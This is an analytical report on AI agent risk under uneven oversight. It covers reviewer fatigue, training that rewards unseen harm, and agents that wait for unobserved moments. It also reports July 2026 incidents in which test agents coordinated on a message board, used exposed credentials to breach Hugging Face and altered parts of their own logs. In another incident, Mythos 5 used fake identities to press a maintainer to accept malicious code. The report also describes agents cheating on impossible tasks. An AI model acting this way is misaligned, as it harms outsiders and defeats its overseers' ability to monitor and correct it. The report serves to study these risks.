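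A developer usually knows more about an agent's goals than these theorems assume, because the developer chose the reward, but training may have instilled slightly different goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) shows that past behaviour, even from a competent agent, generally gives only upper and lower bounds on how much the agent will prefer one action to another once conditions change. If the preference could go either way within those bounds, the developer can't tell from the records whether the agent will open the database.

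## How can an agent come to act where oversight is weak?

A developer's incident records include only what a person or program noticed. If the web shop's coding agent deletes twenty old orders during a night run and nobody opens the log, the deletions are never recorded as an incident. How much harm goes unnoticed depends partly on which situations the agent acts in, because people and automated checks monitor some situations much more closely than others.

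### Why the average level of oversight misleads

Let *m*(*s*) be the chance that someone or something notices a harm that occurs in situation *s*. The harm that nobody notices is then

Σ *d*(*s*) *h*(*s*) (1 − *m*(*s*))

Suppose an engineer watches the shop's agent for 90% of its running time and notices 95% of the harm it does then. During the other 10%, mostly at night, a simple filter detects 20% of the harm. The average of *m* over the agent's running time is 0.875. Suppose also that the agent causes 0.001 units of harm per hour overall.

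| Where the harm falls | Noticed per hour | Unnoticed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the agent's time | 0.000875 | 0.000125 |
| All in the well-watched part | 0.00095 | 0.00005 |
| All in the poorly watched part | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |

Total harm is the same in every row, but 6.4 times as much goes unnoticed when it all falls in the poorly watched part as when it is spread evenly. In general, unnoticed harm equals average harm times (1 − average *m*), minus the covariance of *h* and *m* over the agent's time. Calculating unnoticed harm from the average level of oversight is accurate only if that covariance is zero, meaning that harm is no more likely where oversight is weak.

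The shop's incident count would be misleading about which agent is safer. An agent whose harm all falls at night produces 0.0002 noticed incidents per hour, compared with 0.000875 for an agent whose harm is spread evenly, so it looks more than four times safer. Dividing by the average *m* to allow for missed incidents gives 0.00023, which is still less than a quarter of the true figure.

Unnoticed harm can also grow while total harm stays the same. If the poorly watched share of the agent's time rises from 10% to 20%, the unnoticed part of an evenly spread harm of 0.001 rises from 0.000125 to 0.0002.

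(The formula counts whether anyone notices, not when. An engineer who rejects a command before it runs prevents the harm, whereas one who reads the log the next morning can only repair it, if there is a backup.)

Harm can end up where oversight is weak for at least four reasons. People delegate longer tasks as their trust grows, reviewers tire, training corrects only the harm that someone saw, and an agent may prefer to be unobserved. The first two are how people respond to the agent, and they would happen even if the agent had no preferences about oversight.

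### Delegation grows with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. New users did so in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

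Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and instead monitor the agent, intervening when something looks wrong. That may be right, but the interruption rate shows only that users are present some of the time. Estimating *m* would require knowing what share of the harmful actions they interrupt. Some of the difference may also arise because people who trust agents more are more likely to keep using the product and become experienced users.

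The longest turns also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January.

On Anthropic's public programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which included writing a compiler and searching for unknown security flaws. If complex tasks also offer more ways to do damage, oversight is weaker where harm is more likely. Only 0.8% of actions in the same data appeared to be irreversible, although a model made that classification and Anthropic could not see what happened after each action.

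An independent survey found a similar pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they give their agents and how closely they review seven kinds of action before approving them. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Those who gave agents more autonomy did this more often in 48 of 77 pairings of a type of work with a type of action, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

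Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about the agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code and reviewing actions catch different harms, since a command that deletes data or reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

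Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the comparisons are more informative than the percentages.

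### Reviewers who approve almost everything

The largest experiment on reviewer fatigue comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for its own product. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explained why an automatic check would replace most permission prompts, and most of the evidence favours the check.

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they do push back on some things, though people may reject a plan over taste, which is rarely a reason to reject a command.

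To measure attention directly, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command (approving it had no effect). The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not fall.

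The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may well be more careful with their own files. The decline could also reflect a change in who was being prompted, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Neither effect seems large enough for 13.6% to count as good oversight.

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. That is about 5%, well below their overall rate, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Using both would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

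The 89% should be weighed against an earlier result from the same company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Both accounts advise people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

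Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An automatic check avoids human fatigue, but every customer has the same one, so if it handles a kind of situation badly, oversight of that situation is weak for every customer.

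Because human attention runs down, *m* depends on how many requests came before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that sends five hundred. The second program's routine requests use up the limited attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous one, even though sending more actions for review seems safer. The same command from the same agent can therefore be watched well in the morning and poorly in the afternoon. An assessor who lists "deleting files, with human approval" as one situation would average over that difference.

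Prompts can fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the files. For example, approving a request to run an installation script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains, and a fresh reviewer would be no better at judging that from the prompt.

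Over months, reviewers may approve more of an agent's work because they get careless or because they learn that the agent is reliable. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects, 11,429 reviews in all. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

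Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because justified trust should raise approvals without reducing inspection. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens this argument. The agents received updates during the study, which did not directly measure the quality of their code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) supports the habit explanation with interviews and survey answers in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Both explanations probably hold for some reviewers, but only habit lowers *m* for the same dangerous action.

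### Training on the harm that someone noticed

Training can make behaviour depend on oversight even if nobody intends it. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns the shop's agent 1 more point in training than honest work, and the developers subtract 2 points whenever they notice the harm. The expected advantage of the shortcut is then

1 − 2*m*(*s*)

In the well-watched situation, where *m* is 0.95, the shortcut loses 0.9 points on average. Where *m* is 0.2, it gains 0.6. Training therefore discourages the shortcut in the first situation and encourages it in the second. The agent can learn this difference without any concept of oversight, as long as something visible distinguishes the two situations, such as the time of day. If it couldn't tell them apart, the shortcut would lose 0.75 points at the average *m* of 0.875, and training would discourage it in both.

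As with the live database earlier, the extra 0.6 points also give the agent a reason to reach the weakly watched situation, so training may produce an unintended preference for being unobserved.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) provides experimental evidence for the first step, that reinforcement learning can amplify an existing difference between a model's behaviour with and without monitoring. The experiments used a constructed setting, so they do not show how often this happens in commercial models.

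Tired reviewers can make the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which reviewers who are no longer paying attention approve whatever reads fluently, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and train on them. The next version learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. This can happen without bad intentions, as long as reviewers approve work that they would not approve after a proper look. The position paper argues that such a loop is possible but does not measure one. The tester experiment makes the loop more plausible because it shows how little an approval can mean late in a session.

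### Do agents prefer to be unobserved?

The International AI Safety Report found that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). This does not by itself show that they prefer to be unobserved, because a model may behave differently when watched without doing anything to avoid being watched. To show a preference, a study has to give the model some influence over whether anyone is watching.

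*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, so the model could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60. When its instructions included a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the whole session, it cheated on 8. The model's behaviour depended on what it had read about oversight.

Yet a sentence telling the agent not to cheat in this way, without mentioning any observer, reduced the number of cheats to 1. The notice about the reviewer may therefore have worked largely by making the developer's wishes clear, rather than by raising the risk of getting caught. In a later condition, the instructions falsely described one channel as unrecorded, and none of the four remaining cheats moved there. This is mildly reassuring, but four cases are very few. Even if half of all cheats would move to such a channel, there would be about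 a 6% chance that none of the four did.

Ghosh also found that not mentioning a cheat differs from concealing it. When asked for a final report, the three models in the study admitted all 55 of their cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52. For this kind of harm, *m* depended heavily on whether anyone asked for a report.

Other models may have stronger preferences. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how willing models are to report their own misbehaviour. The less willing models switched off monitoring more often, while the more willing ones rarely did. The preference for weak oversight therefore seems to vary between models, so a rating would have to measure it separately for each.

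### Waiting for an unobserved moment

In the most worrying case, an agent has a goal its developers would correct if they knew about it. If someone notices the agent acting on this goal, the agent loses the chance to pursue it, so it has a reason to behave well until it can act unnoticed.

Let *G* be what the agent gains by acting unnoticed and *L* what it loses if someone notices. Acting is better than never acting if (1 − *m*)*G* > *mL*, which means

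*m* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the agent acts only where *m* is below 0.1. In the web shop, *m* is either 0.95 or 0.2, so the agent behaves perfectly day and night. An agent with no such goal would produce the same record, so an observer could not tell the two apart from the visit distribution or from years of good behaviour at these two levels of oversight. The threshold also rises with *G*, so a big enough opportunity could be worth taking even under fairly good oversight.

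*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* describes a related difficulty with testing. A test of an untrusted agent has to be safe, so developers limit the harm the agent can do, but a useful deployment has to give it some real power. This difference remains however realistic the test is in other ways, and a sufficiently capable agent could wait to act until it was sure that an opportunity was real. The essay adds that today's systems are not arbitrarily intelligent, so developers may be able to put an upper bound on how well a given model can tell tests from deployment.

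The argument needs several things to be true together. The agent must have a conflicting goal that survives training, understand how people oversee it, and value a later success enough to pass up earlier ones. All its copies must show the same restraint, because one copy that misjudges the moment reveals the goal to the developers. In its earlier account of the automatic check, Anthropic lists an agent pursuing a goal of its own as one of four reasons for dangerous actions, and reports not seeing it in practice. The examples in the company's incident log were mostly of overeager agents, which understood the task but took more initiative than the user wanted. (The account predates the incidents of July 2026.)

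An agent that behaves well in tests and badly in use hasn't necessarily been waiting for a chance to misbehave. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that an agent might consider an ambitious, harmful strategy only once it clearly has the means to carry it out. Tests would then find nothing, because the agent would not have considered the strategy during them and so would not have been hiding it.

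Researchers also disagree about whether outside circumstances or the agent itself creates the opportunity to act unobserved. One side calls it a distribution shift, in which deployment includes situations where the harmful act could succeed and training did not. Their remedy is to cover such situations in training or keep the agent out of them. Critics object that this explains very little, because it describes any agent that first does serious harm after training. They point out that an agent might become more capable while its surroundings stay the same, until it recognises an opening that was there all along. It might also change its own situation by influencing the world outside its training environment before anyone has decided to deploy it.

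The two sides are partly describing different terms of the same sum. An agent that waits for weak oversight leaves *d*(*s*) alone and concentrates its harm where *m*(*s*) is low. An agent that selects or creates situations with weak oversight changes *d*(*s*). An agent that becomes able to exploit a situation it has visited many times changes *h*(*s*) there. For an operator, the practical difference is who controls the timing. If the shop's engineers decide to run the agent overnight, they can put a better check in place first, but if the agent schedules a night job for itself, the poorly watched hours begin before the engineers have decided to allow them.

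## What did agents do in the incidents of July 2026?

The web shop's night job is an invented example, but in July 2026, agents in two real tests brought about situations that their evaluators had not planned. The agents acted against people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI ran one test, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran the other. Both tests measured hacking ability by having an agent break into a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

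### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw did not allow a break-in.

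The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. It describes how agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat and noticed signs of other agents working at the same time. One agent set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

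The agents soon learned to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not built this check, so the calculated flags would have passed. Much of the agents' work over the next few days therefore went into getting around a check that did not exist. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gain information for the rest.

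This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed the method, hundreds switched to the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. The attack faded on 12 July, after many runs had ended and the search had turned up little of use about the scorer. Over the whole episode, agents compromised the isolation between them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, they also compromised small parts of the record of their own actions.

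Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

### The fake accounts and the software maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge in simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the scope of the test) against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them.

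The most serious actions came from one long run of Mythos 5, described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). After trying the permitted methods and failing, the model concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and looked for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer had no connection with the test and proposed a change containing malicious code. It also created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change.

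According to SC Media, an outside developer examined the code and warned the maintainer, and the agent tried to discredit the developer from a second account. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it judged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on alert people, when there should have been a technical barrier that could stop a more capable agent.

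### Who supplied which part of the exposure

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the evaluators | Tens of thousands of agents, many running at once; some impossible tasks; isolation that did not hold | Open internet access; the developers' cyber filters switched off; no monitoring built for the test; in some runs, instructions that wrongly ruled out the intended solution |
| Selected by agents | Exposed credentials; Hugging Face as a source of clues | A real software project; its maintainer; other people's AI coding tools |
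| Created by agents | The message board; shared tools and a division of labour; a working way into Hugging Face | Fake identities; malicious code and messages; accounts and instructions left for other agents |

This sorting depends on which agent we consider and when. The agent that set up the message board created a situation. For an agent that OpenAI started on 11 July, the board was already part of its surroundings, so the agent only had to select it. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

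The same thing happened on a smaller scale at AISI. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, so they did not have to invent a false identity of their own.

So an agent's exposure can depend on what other agents have done, including copies of itself. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board when it gets stuck. A developer who tests a hundred agents, one at a time, will almost certainly never see a board. If the developer then runs 20,000 of them in a place where they can find each other's work, the chance that at least one sets up a board is about 86%, and every later agent may come across it. The policy is the same in both cases. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real chance.)

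### What a rating made in June would have missed

An assessor who rated OpenAI's test beforehand, using the method for cars, would have rated contact between agents E0, because the set-up was supposed to rule it out. An E0 removes a hazard from the rating. Tests on single agents would have supported the E0, because a lone agent has no other agent to contact. The assessor would also have had no reason to list "holds another company's credentials" as a situation, because no evaluator had issued those credentials. An agent found them while looking for something else.

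AISI's evaluators knew that agents had internet access, because they had enabled it themselves to let agents download tools. They didn't anticipate that agents would also use it to contact real people. AISI writes that the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models and that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In this report's terms, AISI kept an old exposure estimate while the agents' policy changed.

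A rating based on recent logs might have done better. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. With those logs, the assessor would have added "outside the test environment" to the list. I doubt the logs would have given a usable figure for it, though, because the number of agents in the attack depended on a board that did not exist until 8 July.

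### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the run. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the earlier record so that the model doesn't run out of context. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the replies, so nothing reached anyone outside.

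With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find those 3 runs concerning, but the drop from 25 to 3 also matters. The model mostly obeyed a direct prohibition, yet it ignored facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. Similarly, in Ghosh's cheating experiment, a plain sentence against cheating worked better than a notice about a reviewer.

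These replays begin with the attack already under way, so they measure whether the model stops an attack, not how often it starts one. The two may differ widely. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings, recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but the model almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, but using one is just as common among real developers. In 21% it cited how well the project fitted the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Occasionally it cited its own posts on the project's page. In the last two cases the model treated the results of its own choices as independent facts. The unedited summary also described real people with words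 such as "persona" and "sim", so the model could reread the mistake at every later step, much like the planted errors in the running-sum experiments.

All the invalid reasons supported a conclusion that let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence on that point as indirect.

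### Newer models attack less and suspect a test more

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and the researchers counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
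|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column shows that a zero can have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attempt it. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since most of its runs filled the context before they reached the turn limit.

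The 60% for Mythos 5 is the rate within a situation where the permitted methods have already failed and an outsider is within reach. In the notation used earlier, it belongs to *h*(*s*). It does not measure *d*(*s*), which is how often the model gets into that situation in ordinary work.

Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they were also much more likely to say they might be in a test of whether they behave as intended (an alignment test). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the replies from its tools were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

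Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's analysis, confirms the count of 9 runs in 43 and notes that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models were off. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic also rated the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index, though this time the model had tried the permitted methods first.

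XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised they were being tested. Nothing published so far settles this. In November, cheema pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic, in its document on Mythos 5.2, reports such awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. Until someone measures that effect, the fall from 60% to nearly zero is only weak evidence about how these models act when they think a situation is real.

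### Did the agents make the hazard, or did the tests?

AISI concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had allowed internet access, switched off the filters and given no instruction against social engineering. Some of its instructions also made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden part of the network in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. Similarly, OpenAI's agents cheated mostly when their tasks were impossible.

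A test can create nearly all of an agent's exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, so a simulated attack could become a real one without Claude doing anything to change its situation.

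The July cases are different because agents under the same conditions behaved so differently. In AISI's test, 21% of Mythos 5's runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, a gap this large in that direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because later agents reused an earlier one's accounts. The simulated scenarios give a cleaner comparison, with rates ranging from zero to 60%. AISI adds that in some runs the agent exceeded its scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

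It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the hazard each side supplied. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, and with a different model on the same connection, the maintainer would probably never have heard from anyone. The two causes multiply, so removing either one would have prevented the attack. (AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests, and OpenAI has changed its containment.)

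It is easier to argue that the agents were partly responsible for the scale of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's set-up left an opening, but hundreds of agents used it because other agents had built a board and posted credentials and a working method there. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

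### Rates and motives

Neither case gives a rate that can be applied to ordinary use. In Anthropic's September review, the rate depended heavily on which transcripts were searched. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a hacking test, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four in total, or one in 120 million. At AISI, Mythos 5 had an incident in about one run in five. The two organisations also defined incidents differently, as Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems and AISI counted any unsanctioned action against an outsider.

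The clean records in AISI's test are also limited evidence, because the five models that had them averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its runs would still have a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

At OpenAI, the 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that started. The investigators had data only on agents that used the board, most of which had already gone looking for a way to cheat. Over 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack, but this is weak evidence of what a typical agent would have done if it had stumbled on the same messages. The data also doesn't show how many agents with impossible tasks gave up. Wijk and colleagues add that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account.

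The agents' motives are even harder to establish. According to early reports, including Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. A Hugging Face engineer who helped to reconstruct the intrusion said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. They also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents. Mythos 5, by contrast, often stated in its reasoning that its target was not real. In the replays, 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

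This evidence bears on whether agents prefer to be unobserved, but it comes from what the models wrote, which may not be what determined their actions. When OpenAI's agents wrote about altering their records, their purpose in every case the investigators saw was to get past the automated scorer, not to hide from people. Those records would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

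## Can tests on a fixed set of situations predict the risk?

Most safety tests give an agent less freedom than the two in July did. Developers write or collect a set of situations, run the agent in each one and count the failures. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of test runs that take place in situation *s*, and let *h*(*s*) now stand for the chance of a failure per run there. The test then estimates

Σ *q*(*s*) *h*(*s*)

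whereas the risk in use is Σ *d*(*s*) *h*(*s*). Testers often have good reason to make *q* differ from *d*, because a test that copied ordinary use would spend most of its runs on jobs where little can go wrong.

### Correcting for a known difference

If the developer knows both shares, they can correct the estimate by multiplying each result by *d*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). Suppose the web shop runs half of its tests with the live database open and half without. The agent fails in 4% of the first half and 0.2% of the second, or 2.1% overall. In real use it has the live database open in only 2% of runs, so results from the first half get a weight of 0.04 and those from the second get 1.96. The corrected failure rate is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.28%.

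In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample answers from this version and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

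The method works for answers because a developer can calculate both probabilities, but nobody can calculate in advance how often an agent will enter a situation after release. Angell and colleagues also require that the unsafe version be able to give any answer the original model could give. For situations, this means that *q*(*s*) can't be zero where *d*(*s*) is positive. If the shop tests its agent only in a private copy with no password to the live database, no number of runs will produce results from the live database to reweight.

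### What 3,000 clean runs can hide

Situations that a test rarely includes are almost as much of a problem as those it leaves out. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, as long as situations arise in deployment in the same proportions as in the test.

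Suppose one situation made up 0.1% of the test runs but makes up 5% of runs in deployment. The agent encountered it only three times in the test. An agent that fails there 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all three runs, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Deployment risk could therefore be as high as 5% × 63%, or about 3.2%, which is 32 times the original bound.

| Clean visits to the situation | Failure rate there that the test can't exclude | Possible contribution to deployment risk | Test runs needed if 0.1% of them reach it |
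|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 3.2% | 3,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 30,000 |
| 149 | 2% | 0.1% | 149,000 |

A tester who suspected this situation could start 149 runs there directly and avoid almost all of the work in the last column. But it is hard to know which situation to add. In July, a tester would have had to think of a message board that agents had not yet built.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a general limit that doesn't require a list of situations, for hypotheses that a self-modifying agent checks against a finite set of test cases. If a share ρ of the cases would have to change to turn the test distribution into the deployment distribution, the certified risk rises by at most ρ. In the example, ρ is 4.9%, and the limit is 5% instead of 3.2% because it allows for every changed case being a failure. This limit can be too loose to be useful for agents.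 In the earlier example of a connection that stays open, changing one choice in a thousand moved about 17% of the agent's time, which would add 17 percentage points to the limit.

### Does safe behaviour carry over to new tasks?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that an agent's safety carries over to new tasks less well than its ability to do them, and that better training may not fully fix this. If they are right, testers have less reason to accept gaps in coverage when an agent acts safely on the tested tasks. The risks in their set-up are a known set of banned states, which the agent must avoid, and disturbances, which it must handle.

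Their theorem concerns a simple control problem in which the state of a system changes by a linear rule and the controller's action is a matrix *K* times the state. Another matrix, *Q*, defines the task by setting the penalty for each deviation. For each task, control theory gives one best *K* if safety doesn't matter and another if the controller must do as well as possible under the worst disturbance of limited size. A learner is given the right *K* for some tasks and must infer it for the rest.

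This is harder if similar tasks need very different controllers. Let Lip be the most that *K* can change per unit of change in *Q*. Under some technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (*a*(2 + 4*b*²*r*)) × Lip(unsafe)

Here *a* measures how much of the state carries over to the next step, *b* how strongly actions affect the state, and *r* the penalty on the least penalized action. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and is highest when *a*, *b* and *r* all reach their extremes in the same direction of the state. With the simulation values *b* = 0.5, *r* = 1 and α = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.243/*a*. At *a* = 0.05, the safe controller is at least 4.9 times as sensitive to the task. At *a* = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.81, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive, although it was consistently more sensitive in the simulations. The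 theorem covers risk handling but not avoidance.

The experiments cover both. In each one, a learner imitated either a safe teacher or a teacher that ignored safety:

- **Quadcopter.** A simulated drone flew to a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another coped with gusts of up to 20% of the drone's weight. The learners trained on 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.
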